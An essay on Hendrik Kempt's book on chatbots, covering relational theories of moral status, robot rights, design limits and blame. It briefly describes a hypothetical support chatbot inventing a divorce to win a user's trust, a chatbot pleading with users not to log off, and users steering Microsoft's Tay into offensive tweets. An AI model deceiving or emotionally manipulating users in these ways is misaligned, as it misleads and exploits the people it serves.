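# Hendrik Kempt's "Chatbots and the Domestication of AI: A Relational Approach"

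## What is the book, and which debate did it enter?

*Chatbots and the Domestication of AI* (2020), by Hendrik Kempt, is a work of philosophy about the social place of chatbots, programs that converse with people in text or speech. Kempt argues that chatbots bring a new uncertainty into human conversation, and that people could reduce it by giving these programs a status of their own. He thinks people could then benefit from the technology without the losses it would otherwise bring.

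Palgrave Macmillan published the 183-page book in September 2020 in the series Social and Cultural Studies of Robots and AI. Kempt was then a research associate at the Institute for Applied Ethics at RWTH Aachen, a technical university in Germany, and had been a visiting scholar at the University of Southern California and at Brown. The paperback, Kempt (2021), has seven chapters. The five between the introduction and the conclusion cover method, social relationships, how conversational programs work, chatbots as social agents, and the "social reverberations" of accepting them. Kempt considers the chapter on chatbots as social agents the core of the book because it extends an account of relationships between people to machines.

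Kempt makes this proposal because he thinks people describe social life with too few categories, and none of them fits a thing that talks but is not human. He blames this shortage for engineers' habit of building ever more humanlike machines and for the fear those machines arouse. He also thinks it explains why some people cannot imagine relating to a machine at all.

### Talking programs in early 2020

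Kempt wrote the book before ChatGPT. He cites web pages in the sixth chapter with access dates of February 2020, almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbots most people had used by then were voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, and the chat windows companies use to filter customer complaints. Nyholm (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, describes these as limited to either voice or text, and often openly artificial. He contrasts them with later systems such as Google's LaMDA, a large language model, which is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, declared LaMDA a sentient person after his exchanges with it.

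*The Three Social Dimensions of Chatbot Technology* (2025) notes that the word "chatbot" covers a variety of techniques. A.L.I.C.E., which Richard Wallace developed in 1995, used one of the simpler ones. According to King's College London's history of chatbots, Wallace assumed that a programmer could predict most of the responses a conversation needs and write them in advance. By 2020, machine learning had become the standard method in AI. Kempt expected conversational programs to keep getting more sophisticated, but he wanted readers to temper any hope or fear that a general artificial intelligence was close.

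Kempt's example of where things were heading was Google Duplex, a virtual assistant from 2018 that mixes thinking noises and interjections into its speech. He observed that engineers who work on language have only human speakers to imitate, so the better they do their job, the more deceptive the product. Someone who hears an "um" on the telephone can no longer take it as evidence of a person, which is probably the uncertainty his thesis refers to.

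Kempt chose to write about chatbots rather than robots mainly because no earlier technology had managed stable, interactive communication with people in their own language. His second reason concerned where a machine's intelligence is located. A "smart fridge" is an ordinary fridge with software and a network connection, so calling the fridge itself smart confuses the appliance with its software. Kempt thought philosophers made the same mistake about robots, since the algorithm that runs a robot could run on other hardware or in many copies at once. He knew that some researchers think many cognitive capacities require a body, but replied that this would not make the robot the intelligent entity. That reply is too quick, because if a capacity requires a body, the software alone does not have it. But the argument from language does not depend on this point, and it is enough to justify his choice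 of subject.

Kempt's choice to write about chatbots set him a little apart. Researchers in human–machine communication and media studies were already examining talking machines, and Kempt wanted to add a philosopher's judgement about how people ought to build and treat them. Philosophers had mostly asked such questions about physical robots that had a face or fur and could be kicked.

### The properties approach and its weak point

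They asked whether a machine could have moral status, the standing of a being whose treatment matters morally for its own sake. Philosophers also call such a being a moral patient, meaning that it can be wronged, whether or not it can do wrong itself. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) traces the question back through Hilary Putnam, who wrote in 1964 that the "civil rights of robots" might become a real problem sooner than anyone expected.

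The usual way of answering starts from what a being is like. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, named this the properties approach, and Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, set it out as a short argument:

1. Some property, say the ability to suffer, is enough to give a being moral status.
2. This particular being has that property.
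3. So this being has moral status.

Peter Singer's case for animals takes this form, with the ability to suffer as the property. Tom Regan's does too, with a more demanding property: having wants, beliefs, memories and expectations, and a welfare that matters to oneself. The argument can only show that a being has moral status. To exclude a robot, a philosopher must also claim that nothing without the property has moral status. That claim is much stronger, and people in this debate often leave it unstated.

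Critics attack both premises. Philosophers disagree about which property matters, and even if they agreed, they would still have to show that a given being has it. People can't observe another creature's suffering directly, for example, so they infer it from behaviour, or from a body and an evolutionary history like their own. In 2010 Coeckelbergh added that the usual thresholds are so high that no existing robot comes near them, so the theory can't guide how people treat the robots they already live with. He also pointed out that infants fail many of the proposed tests, though hardly anyone would exclude them from moral consideration.

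The point about observation is more limited than its proponents sometimes suggest. Doubt about whether an octopus suffers is a reason for care and more research, but it doesn't undermine the idea that suffering is what matters. Coeckelbergh himself has since written that people today are sure that dogs and cats suffer, so he does not think the evidence is always inadequate. Observation is least reliable where engineers have deliberately copied the outward signs of suffering. A program built to reproduce human speech can produce complaints of pain whether or not it feels any, so its words are poor evidence either way. Chatbots, Kempt's subject, are therefore a harder case for the properties approach than most of the animals in the literature.

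### Coeckelbergh's alternative

In 2010, Coeckelbergh proposed grounding moral consideration in social relations. People extend it to an entity within a relationship and a wider social setting; the entity does not carry it around like a backpack, to use his image. The entity's features still count, but only as they appear to the people involved. On this view, a robot's whimper matters because of how someone hears it, whatever happens inside the machine.

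So there is little sense in debating the rights of robots in general. A companion robot and a factory robot could merit different treatment even if they were equally intelligent, just as people treat a pet and a farm pig differently. Coeckelbergh wanted philosophers to examine those relationships, including the meat industry, before asking what kind of animal a pig is. He allowed for degrees of consideration and tentatively suggested "soft rights" for robots that take part in social life. He was much less willing to compromise with Mary Anne Warren, who counts both a being's own properties and its relationships. He objected that the two kinds of criteria rest on conflicting pictures of society. Perhaps they do, but people seem to combine them easily when they think about dogs. They think it wrong to hurt any dog because it feels pain, and also think they owe their own dog more.

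In later work, Coeckelbergh looked more closely at how people come to ascribe moral status. In *The Moral Standing of Machines* (2013), he describes this as a study of the "conditions of possibility" of such judgements. In other words, by the time a person wonders what she owes a robot, her language and habits, which may include calling it by a name, have already shaped how she sees it.

None of this yet tells her what to do, and Coeckelbergh came to admit as much. That somebody cares about a teddy bear, he conceded in a later paper, does not seem to justify giving the bear moral standing. To close the gap he borrowed from Immanuel Kant. Kant held that a man who has his old dog shot, once it can no longer earn its keep, breaks no duty to the dog but damages the kindness in himself that he owes to other people. The dog gets what Coeckelbergh calls indirect moral standing, and he argued that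 a robot can get it in the same way. Any one of four conditions is enough:

- other people would see someone who mistreated the robot as a bad person, or as a danger to humans;
- a human being has become attached to it;
- it is a partner in some worthwhile joint activity, such as play or care;
- the user seriously doubts whether it has moral standing or not.

This was quite a change of direction for Coeckelbergh, who had complained in 2010 that indirect arguments were hardly moral at all, because they based the whole reason for protecting a thing on the person protecting it. The four conditions are more social than the arguments he had in mind then, but they still base protection on human beings. They also presuppose that human beings matter in their own right, which looks like a properties approach for one species. Coeckelbergh saw this problem and suggested treating the standing of humans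 as a working assumption, open to revision, leaving a fuller answer for later. He did not see how robots could have any direct standing.

### Gunkel's alternative

David Gunkel, who teaches communication studies at Northern Illinois University, reached a relational view by a different route. His book *The Machine Question* appeared in 2012. Kellogg interviewed him about it in *Do Machines Have Rights?*, after a lecture in which Gunkel had urged his audience to rethink the division between human and machine. He wanted to do more than move machines across that division. In an essay from the same period, he argued that the concepts of moral agent and moral patient already exclude others, and that philosophers should examine how moral reasoning does this before granting rights.

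*Robot Rights* (2018) is more systematic. Gunkel separates the question of whether robots can have rights from whether they should, and examines the four combinations of answers. Ginszt (2019), in *The Status of Robots in Moral and Legal Systems*, notes that Gunkel endorses none of them. According to Ignas Kalpokas's review for the LSE, Gunkel argues that calling robots mere tools ignores their growing effect on people and treats one European idea of human nature as universal. Promising them rights once they become conscious still judges them by a human standard. Gunkel also finds human exceptionalism in the third position, which holds that lawmakers could already grant robots rights but shouldn't, and that engineers should avoid building things to which people would feel obliged. The fourth position would protect robots because people love them, which Gunkel dismisses as sentimentalism that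 uses robots for the sake of human feelings.

Gunkel's own answer draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that ethics begins with encountering another person, before any theory about what that person is. Gunkel extends this idea to machines, which Levinas did not do. He writes that whatever someone meets is "first and foremost experienced in relationship to us", and that the moral question is how to respond. Times Higher Education's *Robot Rights, by David J. Gunkel*, describes this as putting the "should" before the "can". Kalpokas objects that the encounter still requires a human being, so Gunkel's account keeps the human-centred view he criticises in others.

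Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say they agree on the main idea and differ in sources and emphasis. Gunkel writes about otherness and wants to take apart the distinction between persons and things. Coeckelbergh focuses more on how language and technology shape moral judgement, and less on the standing of machines. They seem to differ more than they say, because one of Coeckelbergh's four conditions is human attachment, which is very close to the ground Gunkel rejected as sentimental.

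### A robot dog

Suppose a widower has lived for eight years with a robot dog that greets him at the door. A burglar smashes it, and the man mourns. Whom did the burglar wrong?

If only the ability to suffer counts, the burglar wronged the widower and nobody else. The man's grief matters in full, while an identical dog in a warehouse would be merely stock. On his 2010 view, Coeckelbergh could say that the burglar also failed in a modest obligation to the dog, which arose from its place in the household and would not be owed to the dog in the warehouse. On his later view, the dog has standing because of the man's attachment, their companionship and what the smashing suggests about the burglar. Each of these reasons depends on a human being, so in practice this view comes close to the first. Gunkel would base the dog's protection on the moment when the burglar faced it and had to respond, rather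 than on the widower's feelings, but he offers no rule for what the response should have been.

Henrik Skaug Sætra has objected that such relational answers still depend on properties. The widower grew fond of the dog because it moved and turned its head towards him, and he would not have mourned a brick. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never meant to abolish properties, only to reverse the order. In their view, people first treat something as mattering, then find qualities in it that justify their treatment. People often do think this way, and even Sven Nyholm, who criticises Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, mostly agrees. But he argues that the order in which people reach a judgement does not settle what makes it correct, and their reply does not really answer this objection.

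### Where Kempt stands

By 2020 anyone writing on the subject had to address this work. In the literature that Harris searched, 73 of the 256 publications by other authors mention Gunkel. Kempt cites both of Gunkel's books and Coeckelbergh's 2010 argument, together with opponents of robot rights such as Joanna Bryson. In the abstract of his sixth chapter, he calls his relational approach, pragmacentrism, "similar to" the positions of Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, and finds that such an approach defuses many of the issues behind the robot rights debate. He claims only a similarity there, which does not show that he took his view from them.

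Gunkel and Coeckelbergh began with moral standing and asked how relationships affect it. Kempt instead began with the social categories people use to place one another, and his precedent was pets, which humans have already brought into social life. He also pointed to friendships that exist entirely online as evidence that a meaningful relationship does not need two bodies in the same room. The case for chatbots needs this evidence because, unlike robot dogs, they have no bodies.

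## How does Kempt argue that chatbots can be domesticated?

Most people treat a pet dog as belonging to a category of its own, distinct from both small humans and equipment. Anyone who hears the word "pet" knows roughly what the animal may do in the house and what its owner owes it. Kempt describes inventing such a category for chatbots as "akin to a second domestication", the first being the domestication of animals.

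Reconstructed from Kempt's introduction and the order of his sections, the argument has six steps:

1. People give one another a social place by means of labels, which Kempt calls social descriptors.
2. Descriptors make relationships possible, because they tell people what to expect of each other.
3. Non-humans can have a social place as well. Domestication is the social technique by which people gave one to pets.
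4. Chatbots make people uncertain about whom or what they are talking to, and no existing category fits them.
5. A new status for chatbots would reduce this uncertainty.
6. People should therefore give chatbots such a status, in a second domestication.

Kempt's section headings move from descriptors to relationships, and the reason given in step 2 is the most likely link between the two. The argument depends mostly on the prediction in step 5 that reclassifying a machine would change what people know and expect when they talk to it.

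### Labels and relationships

"Friend", "colleague" and "aunt" are natural examples of social descriptors. Kempt also counts gender as a "relational descriptor". Many people think of gender as a fact about one person, so he seems to use the term broadly, for any label that affects how others relate to someone.

Much in ordinary conversation depends on such labels. Kempt, Lavie and Nagel (2023), in *Appropriateness is all you need!*, observe that the topics and tone people find acceptable vary with their relationship and with who else is present. A man answers "How are you?" differently when his doctor asks than when a cashier does, because he knows his relationship to each.

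Psychologists similarly study the norms attached to each type of relationship, such as how much care or obedience people expect from a friend, a neighbour or a boss. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) extends this work to machines, and notes that people bring familiar scripts, including politeness and taking turns, to voice assistants and service robots, sometimes without realising it. If that is right, people who lack a suitable category for a chatbot borrow expectations from the nearest human role, which makes Kempt's worry about too few categories more pressing.

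Kempt's own example is less helpful, because it supports the claim that people can relate to artefacts but leaves open whether they need a new label to do so. He says many children care for plastic pets as they would for living ones, and he compares people who can't imagine relating to a talking program with people who rejected the idea of relating to a toy pet. But the children have stretched an existing category, "pet", to cover a piece of plastic, rather than inventing a new one.

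### Two meanings of domestication

In biology, domestication takes many generations, during which people breed animals for the traits they want. Kempt is more interested in how people gave some animals a place in the household and put them in a category that includes no humans. He uses this as his precedent for chatbots.

Kempt's argument also has a counterpart to breeding, which is design. People can choose what form chatbots take, and Kempt would like the community to make that choice democratically. Design could make domesticating chatbots much quicker than domesticating animals was. It also makes the process easier to abuse, since the companies that design chatbots have commercial reasons to prefer one kind of relationship to another.

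The precedent for domestication includes farm animals such as pigs and hens, as well as pets. A farm pig has a clear social category, and that category is part of what allows people to slaughter it. How well people treat a being, and how well the arrangement works for others, therefore depends more on the norms that come with its category than on whether it has a category of its own.

Media scholars use "domestication" differently, to describe how households absorb a new technology. A family buys a device, finds a spot for it, fits it into the day's routine and talks about it with other people. This domestication theory grew out of British research around 1990 on television and home computers. *The quasi-domestication of social chatbots* applies it to users of Replika, a companion chatbot.

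A device can be domesticated in the media scholars' sense but not in Kempt's. A family that uses a smart speaker in the kitchen to time eggs has domesticated it in the first sense. In Kempt's sense, there may be nothing to domesticate yet, because nobody in the kitchen relates to the device as a partner in conversation. Media scholars describe what users do with a product, whereas Kempt recommends what a society should do about a new kind of conversation partner.

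### What people are uncertain about

Kempt calls the uncertainty "epistemic", meaning that it concerns what people know or can know. In an invented example, Anna opens the support chat on her health insurer's website and tells someone called Sam that she has been drinking since her separation. Sam replies that he went through the same thing after his own divorce, but Anna can't tell whether he is human.

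If Sam is human, he has told Anna about his own divorce and she has some reason to take his advice seriously, but if he is a program, the divorce never happened. Anna also doesn't know whether a stranger has just learned about her drinking, or whether it would be rude to close the window without saying goodbye. Chatbots can also make conversations between people less certain, since Anna may doubt the sympathy of the next human adviser she talks to in a chat window.

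Now suppose the insurer tells her that Sam is a chatbot. This settles her initial uncertainty about what she was talking to, and she knows that the divorce was made up. But she may still wonder what Sam is to her, including whether she has confided in anyone and whether Sam's sympathy was worth anything.

Kempt's new status would mainly help with her later uncertainty. She couldn't use it to work out what Sam is, because a category is of little use to someone who can't tell what belongs in it. Pets never raised this problem because nobody mistakes them for people. So Kempt's proposal only works if people can recognise chatbots as chatbots, and his search for alternatives to humanlike design is a necessary part of the argument. The need for recognisable chatbots also conflicts with the Turing test, whose "human limits" Kempt discusses in his fourth chapter. A program passes that test when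 a judge takes it for a human being, so one that made its nature obvious would fail.

There is some evidence against the sceptical reply that companies need only disclose that Sam is a program, and that no new status is needed. The users in *Digital Companionship* (2025), a study of AI companions and assistants, knew that people had built their chatbots, which made them more reluctant to credit the programs with deeper human qualities. Yet they felt real emotional depth in the relationships, and many still ascribed sentience, autonomy or personhood to the chatbot. Most of the Replika users described an emotional connection at least as strong as those they had with people, though all the users also saw gaps that only other people could fill.

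Even after disclosure, these users evidently still had much to work out. But they had chosen to use such products, whereas Anna had only wanted help from her insurer. Their answers also don't show that a new category would have made things clearer. The users may have lacked a word for the relationship, as Kempt would expect, or they may simply have grown attached to a product designed to encourage attachment.

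### Human, tool or a third kind of thing

Anna could go on treating Sam as if he were human. This requires no new concepts, and the borrowed scripts encourage it. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2025) objects that such interactions often offend human dignity. It argues that chatbots mimic human speech but lack the moral and rational capacities that respect between persons requires, so treating them as moral agents is incompatible with the user's own dignity. That seems too severe for someone who thanks a voice assistant, but it is more persuasive about Anna, who confided in Sam in response to a made-up story about a divorce. In *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2025) warn that ascribing the wrong social role to a program can lead to more practical harms, emotional manipulation and unwarranted trust.

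She could also decide that Sam is a tool, like the insurer's claims form. This view is probably the most accurate about what the program can do, and it keeps attention on the company that runs it. Classification also matters to lawyers. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* points out that liability law treats an AI system differently depending on whether it counts as a product or a service. But people find the tool view hard to live by. They follow the norms of conversation with anything that converses, and the users who credited their companions with personhood already knew that the companions were artefacts.

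Kempt prefers a third category, and recent research gives some support to his description. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too heavily on companion chatbots, concludes that such a companion is more than a substitute for a friend, therapist or romantic partner. It describes the interaction as "a distinctive relationship-like form" and notes that other researchers have usually explained it with concepts made for older relationships. Some users rehearsed difficult conversations with the chatbot before having them offline, or tried out pronouns. But the same flexibility could narrow a young person's social world as well as widen it. A new kind of relationship can still be bad for the person in it, so the third category also needs rules.

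People like Anna already know the word "chatbot", but they lack a shared understanding of how to behave towards one and what to expect from it. Kempt notes that hardly any social norms exist specifically for chatbots to follow. He proposes admitting chatbots to conversation "as chatbots", with a default role of their own, and keeping them out of roles that depend on typically human traits. For Anna, this might mean that Sam never claims a past, that it tells her who can read the chat, and that everyone knows she may leave without a goodbye.

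A defender of the tool view could accept nearly all of this. A regulator could forbid a program from inventing a divorce, just as it forbids false claims on vitamin packets, without creating a new kind of social being. Kempt's proposal adds something only where the rules concern the relationship itself, such as what it means to confide in a chatbot or whether one can be rude to it. Those questions are real, but they account for less of Anna's trouble than talk of new "ontological" classifications would suggest.

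### Do relationships show who matters?

So far Kempt's argument has been about a social place, which need not involve moral status. He takes up moral status in a section called "Patiency and Pragmacentrism". Patiency is the condition of being a moral patient. He seems to have modelled "pragmacentrism" on terms such as anthropocentrism, which puts human beings at the centre of ethics, and pathocentrism, which puts suffering there. The Greek *pragma* means a deed or a matter in hand, so pragmacentrism presumably puts practice at the centre and makes a being's moral standing depend on how people deal with it.

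*Dangerous liaisons* (2025) raises a difficulty for relational approaches like Kempt's. People often go wrong in how they relate morally to others, and social AI makes mistakes more likely because developers design it to evoke moral responses. It displays traits and mirrors forms of interaction that would rightly matter in a human or an animal. If relationships determine moral status, a company could give its product that status by designing it to form the right relationships with people. If we can't take such interactions at face value, philosophers need a further basis for deciding which relationships properly confer moral status.

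Kaczmarek, in *The Moral Status of AI and the Precautionary Principle*, describes the harm such a mistake could do. Someone who takes a relational approach and is attached to an AI might let it use up resources at the expense of the natural environment, to which they feel no attachment. Kaczmarek calls this normative over-attribution, and distinguishes it from the factual error of believing that an AI is sentient when it isn't. Correcting the factual error would not correct the over-attribution, because the person could already know that the AI feels nothing.

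*Dangerous liaisons* is mainly about the moral status of human beings. Some philosophers say that people matter because of the practices through which they come to respect one another, rather than because of a trait such as reason. If a machine can take part in interactions that look the same, those practices no longer distinguish human beings very well. Kempt may have a reply in his section on relationships "qua humanity", which people have with one another simply as humans and which a chatbot can't enter. But if only humans can enter these relationships, moral status again depends on a property.

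The objection is much weaker against the new social category. Kempt and colleagues later wrote that a chatbot can have a position in conversation without moral standing, and that whether its fluent speech should earn it moral consideration is "a different question entirely". A society could agree on how to talk to Sam and also agree that nobody can wrong Sam. Even so, the way a chatbot is designed to appear could distort the choice of category. Users may call a program a "friend" if it remembers their birthdays and says it missed them, even if philosophers recommend a different label.

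Kempt sees a danger of this kind. He follows his account of domestication with a section entitled "Against Relational Arbitrariness", so he evidently does not think any relationship is as good as any other. His introduction offers two possible standards for telling them apart. He wants human–machine relationships to benefit everyone involved, and he wants democratic agreement on how people design the machines. Both standards come from outside the relationship, so a user's attachment to a chatbot could not satisfy them by itself. They are sensible standards for a social role, and they would rule out a companion that its makers built to keep lonely people paying.

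Other philosophers have looked for a standard within the relationship. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity*, criticize the existing criteria and propose continuity instead. Continuity would exclude brief attachments, but it may be easy to produce artificially. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* defines "relational continuity" as the user's sense that past exchanges remain part of an ongoing relationship, and a company can produce that sense by giving its chatbot a memory.

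Kempt's two standards are harder to fake, but they don't settle who is a moral patient. The farm pig's category suits most people, and they could confirm it by a democratic vote. We can say that the arrangement still wrongs the pig only if we count the pig among "everyone involved", and the obvious reason to count it is that pigs can suffer.

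## What follows for robot rights, design and blame?

In his sixth chapter, "Social Reverberations", Kempt tests pragmacentrism, his relational approach to moral standing. He asks how relationships with machines would affect relationships between people. His answers concern robot rights, machine design, blame, and a new division in society.

### Robot rights

In October 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to a humanoid robot called Sophia. Kempt cites the press release, along with articles by critics. On the properties approach, a philosopher would have to work out what Sophia is like inside before saying whether it deserved citizenship. A relational approach allows a quicker answer, because people know Sophia as a show robot and nothing in that role warrants citizenship.

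Kempt thinks a relational approach defuses many of the issues behind the robot rights debate, probably for two reasons. Much of the debate rests on the assumption that a machine must be either a person with rights or a mere object, but a machine with its own social place need not be either. People can also agree on rules for dealing with a machine while they disagree about its inner life.

People who base moral standing on the capacity to suffer and people who base it on relationships would still disagree about whether anyone can wrong a machine. Suppose engineers put a chatbot through a million abusive conversations to test it before release. If the chatbot can suffer, the engineers may be doing something terrible. But its only relationship is with them, and they regard it as test equipment, so the relational view gives them little reason to stop.

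Some relational thinkers try to answer this question rather than defuse it. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes judging whether an AI is a moral patient by its capacity for relationships, instead of trying to verify what kind of thing it is. People would then have to agree on what counts as such a capacity, which could be just as hard. After Kempt's book, Gerdes, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2022) collected new papers on the debate in *Should Robots Have Standing?*, including one about whether to save a robot or a human.

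### Robots as servants

Joanna Bryson thinks nobody should ever have to hesitate over that choice. Bryson (2010) argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* that builders should mass-produce a robot's body and back up its memory elsewhere, so that its owner can leave the robot in a burning building. By "slaves" she meant "servants you own", and she did not want anyone to treat a person that way. She later said in *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of the podcast Imaginary Worlds, that she regretted the title because nobody can separate the word from the history of human slavery.

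Bryson counts a digital assistant that listens and talks as a robot, so her argument covers chatbots. She argues that people decide what goals a robot has and that it can't mind being frustrated unless somebody programs it to. She concludes that owners owe it no more than they owe a car or a piano, but that its builders have a duty to make sure it never becomes something to which owners have obligations. She also worries that time spent with machines often replaces time with other people, since people have limited time and attention for relationships. She accepts, though, that some isolated people may benefit.

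The best relational reply to Bryson is that people also own pets. Ownership makes someone responsible for a dog's care, but it doesn't make the dog a tool, and "servant" is also a social role with its own expectations. Kempt makes the comparison with pets, but using it against Bryson is a reconstruction. It shows that a machine could be property and still have a status of its own. Bryson could answer that a dog has a claim on its owner because it suffers, and that builders can leave suffering out of a robot. This assumes that builders know how to do that, and the assumption is weaker for programs that learn from data, because their developers do not write the behaviour line by line.

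### Human welfare

Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, share Bryson's concern for human beings but reject her metaphor. They argue that nobody can enslave or dehumanise something that was never human, and that a robot isn't the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. They think of human life as embodied experience in a social world. In their view, artefacts don't live such a life themselves, but they belong to it in the way a blind person's cane becomes an extension of her body.

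Birhane and van Dijk illustrate the point with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving painful electric shocks to a man who was in fact an actor. Some volunteers were badly shaken, and one searched the newspaper's death notices for his victim. They thought they had done serious harm, but nobody had wronged the actor. Birhane and van Dijk put the robot in the actor's position. A person who torments it may harm himself or coarsen society, but he does the machine no injustice. The analogy explains their view well but can't prove it, because everyone knows the actor was unhurt, whereas opponents in this debate disagree about whether a machine could be hurt.

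Their practical complaint is stronger. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, who uses a wheelchair, was trapped on the road because a delivery robot blocked the ramp to the pavement. Birhane and van Dijk say that asking whether the robot has a right to be there is "like protecting the gun instead of the victim". They would rather philosophers discussed biased software, surveillance in the home and the badly paid workers who label data for machine learning.

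A relational thinker can reply that Ackerman's problem was about the robot's social place. Someone has to decide who gives way on a pavement, whether or not robots have rights. Kempt could offer much of this reply himself, since his chapter is about the effects on human relationships. Birhane and van Dijk also object when Coeckelbergh mentions the emancipation of slaves and women before speculating about robots, because the comparison demeans the people in it. Kempt's proposal to admit chatbots "as chatbots" does not need that comparison. Birhane and van Dijk also charge that the debate about robot rights is a distraction. They show that AI systems harm people, but they offer little evidence that the debate makes this harm worse.

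### Properties as reasons

In 2024 the philosopher Paul Showler raised a different difficulty. If you ask someone why you shouldn't pull a cat's tail, they will probably say that the cat can feel pain. If properties like this do not justify moral concern, a great many people are making the same mistake, and Showler argues that relational thinkers have not explained why they make it.

He also discusses a case from Kestutis Mosakas. Robinson Crusoe is stranded with no social relationships, while Paro, a robot seal used with dementia patients, has many. A relational theory seems to imply that the seal has a higher moral status than the man. Showler suggests that relational theorists could reply that anyone who has to choose between them has already entered a relationship with Crusoe. But this makes relationships too easy to form, since by the same reasoning I enter one with every old chair I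 think of throwing away.

A better answer to the question about the cat is that giving pain as a reason is already part of how people deal with cats. A view centred on practice can therefore keep that reason without claiming that pain would matter in every possible community. The name "pragmacentrism" suggests that Kempt could accept this answer, but he wrote four years before Showler and does not give it himself. The answer is weaker for a community that had always ignored the pain of cats, because its practice would contain no such reason and a critic would have to find one elsewhere.

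Showler wants to keep both approaches for different purposes. Appealing to properties helps people with different outlooks agree on a common rule, as when research ethics boards use sentience to decide how scientists may treat animals. Relational thinking helps people question their habits, for instance when they watch a film such as *Her*. This is good advice about how to deliberate, but it helps less with chatbots, because a regulator who wanted a common rule would first need people to agree on which property is relevant and whether chatbots have it.

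### Limits from design

Kempt finds that human-centred design requires some limits on the relational approach. He cites the international standard for such design, under which developers start from users' needs. He also demands that relationships with machines benefit everyone involved. Together, these points suggest he means that people's ability to form a relationship with a machine does not by itself justify building it.

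If a chatbot pleads with its user whenever she tries to log off, the pleading may well strengthen their relationship, but a human-centred designer would remove it because the user needs to sleep.

The term "user" is too narrow here, though. The robot that blocked Ackerman's way may have served its customer well. She had no relationship with the robot or the customer, so Kempt's limit protects her only if "everyone involved" includes bystanders.

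Honesty is another plausible limit. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, hold that software should not deceive people unless its developers can justify the particular deception. Bryson wants builders to avoid humanlike robots where they can, and to let owners see the program behind a robot's social behaviour. Kempt also looks for alternatives to humanlike design. So people who disagree completely about the status of machines can still agree on much of how to build them.

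### Digital persons

Kempt proposes to understand conversational AI as "digital persons" in order to explain issues of responsibility and blame. The word "person" could mean several things here:

- A moral person can do wrong and answer for it, and others can wrong her.
- A legal person has rights or duties in law. Companies are legal persons, and so are some rivers. In 2017 a committee of the European Parliament proposed a category of "electronic personhood" for robots.
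- A social person is someone others treat as a participant, with a role and expectations to match.

Kempt's purpose seems to require only the social meaning. Some users already treat chatbots roughly this way, and *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) calls their mixture of attachment and reserve "bounded personhood."

Blame is a harder test of the category, and Kempt's bibliography includes a good case from Liu's *The Accountability of AI* (2017). On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, expecting it to improve by talking to people. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019), Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets in 16 hours. Some users got it to repeat what they wrote, and it was soon praising Hitler, attacking feminists and denying the Holocaust. Liu points out that the program could recognise patterns in words without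 knowing who Hitler was. Microsoft took it offline within a day.

The users who set out to corrupt Tay deserve some of the blame. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft called their actions a "coordinated attack" and accepted "full responsibility" for not foreseeing it, but this admission didn't cover the decision to release the program. Miller and colleagues argue that software that keeps learning in public always has weaknesses of this kind, so its developers should expect surprises. They think staff could have kept the offensive tweets from the public by watching Tay closely on its first day. Kempt and colleagues later took a compatible position, writing that designers must make a tool safe for its foreseeable audience as well as its intended one. Tay's foreseeable audience on Twitter included people who would enjoy corrupting a chatbot.

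Calling Tay a digital person explains why a woman who received one of the insulting replies that no human wrote could truthfully say that Tay had insulted her, just as she might say that a dog had bitten her. It also explains why the tweets were shocking, since Tay was taking part in conversations and had broken their norms.

But blame usually involves more than identifying who spoke. Kempt cites Michael McKenna's *Conversation and Responsibility*, which models blame on a conversation in which one person does something, another objects, and the first can then explain herself or apologise. Tay could have tweeted "sorry", but it couldn't have understood what it had done, so the apology people wanted had to come from Microsoft. *Robots to Blame?* (2020) goes further and argues that blaming robots is morally wrong as well as irrational.

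Bryson worries that blaming a machine lets its owners escape responsibility. She compares this to blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison in Iraq, for abuses that their commanders had made possible. She also gives the everyday example of an unstaffed railway station, where nobody is there to apologise or find passengers a taxi when a train misses its stop. Birhane and van Dijk agree that machines "can take no blame", and add that responsibility should not be given to a machine just because it is hard to trace through a complicated system.

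Legal personhood would make this problem worse. If Tay had been a legal person with no money, someone it defamed might have had to sue a defendant that couldn't pay. The Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) predicted that questions of blame would matter far more for educational tools and autonomous weapons, whose victims could lose much more. Social personhood is less dangerous, but it could still help a company's public relations. Even without calling Tay a social person, Microsoft was quick to say that the tweets did not represent "who we are".

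Kempt's comparison with pets suggests a remedy. When a dog causes damage, people scold the dog but make its owner pay. A society could similarly let people say that a chatbot had insulted them, while holding a named company responsible for the insult. This fits the title of Kempt's section on "including non-human agents in normative systems", though it extends his comparison and may not be what he intends. It would preserve what is useful in the category without shielding the maker. Calling a chatbot a "person" would make this arrangement harder to justify, however, because one adult is not normally responsible for what another says.

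### Robophobia and robophilia

Kempt also expects people to come into conflict over machines. He calls the hostile side robophobia and the friendly side robophilia. His publisher lists the tension between "robophobes and robophiles" among the book's main themes.

The columnist Graeme Archer recalls a 1977 story by Chris Boucher that defined "robophobia" as a pathological fear of robots, caused by their lack of body language. Chatbots also have no body language, but Kempt is more concerned that they sound too human.

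Other writers use "robophilia" and "robophobia" somewhat differently. In *On robophilia and robophobia*, Porpora treats robophilia as a philosophical position. He disputes the social theorist Margaret Archer's suggestion that AIs might one day work with humans as persons, because he thinks she understates the role of emotion in personhood. Carrigan (2024), in *Robophobia as a form of prejudice*, applies Archer's term to academics who feel odd discussing ideas with generative AI. He grants that they have an intellectual objection, since the program does not understand them as a friend would, but he suspects that they also have a cultural block.

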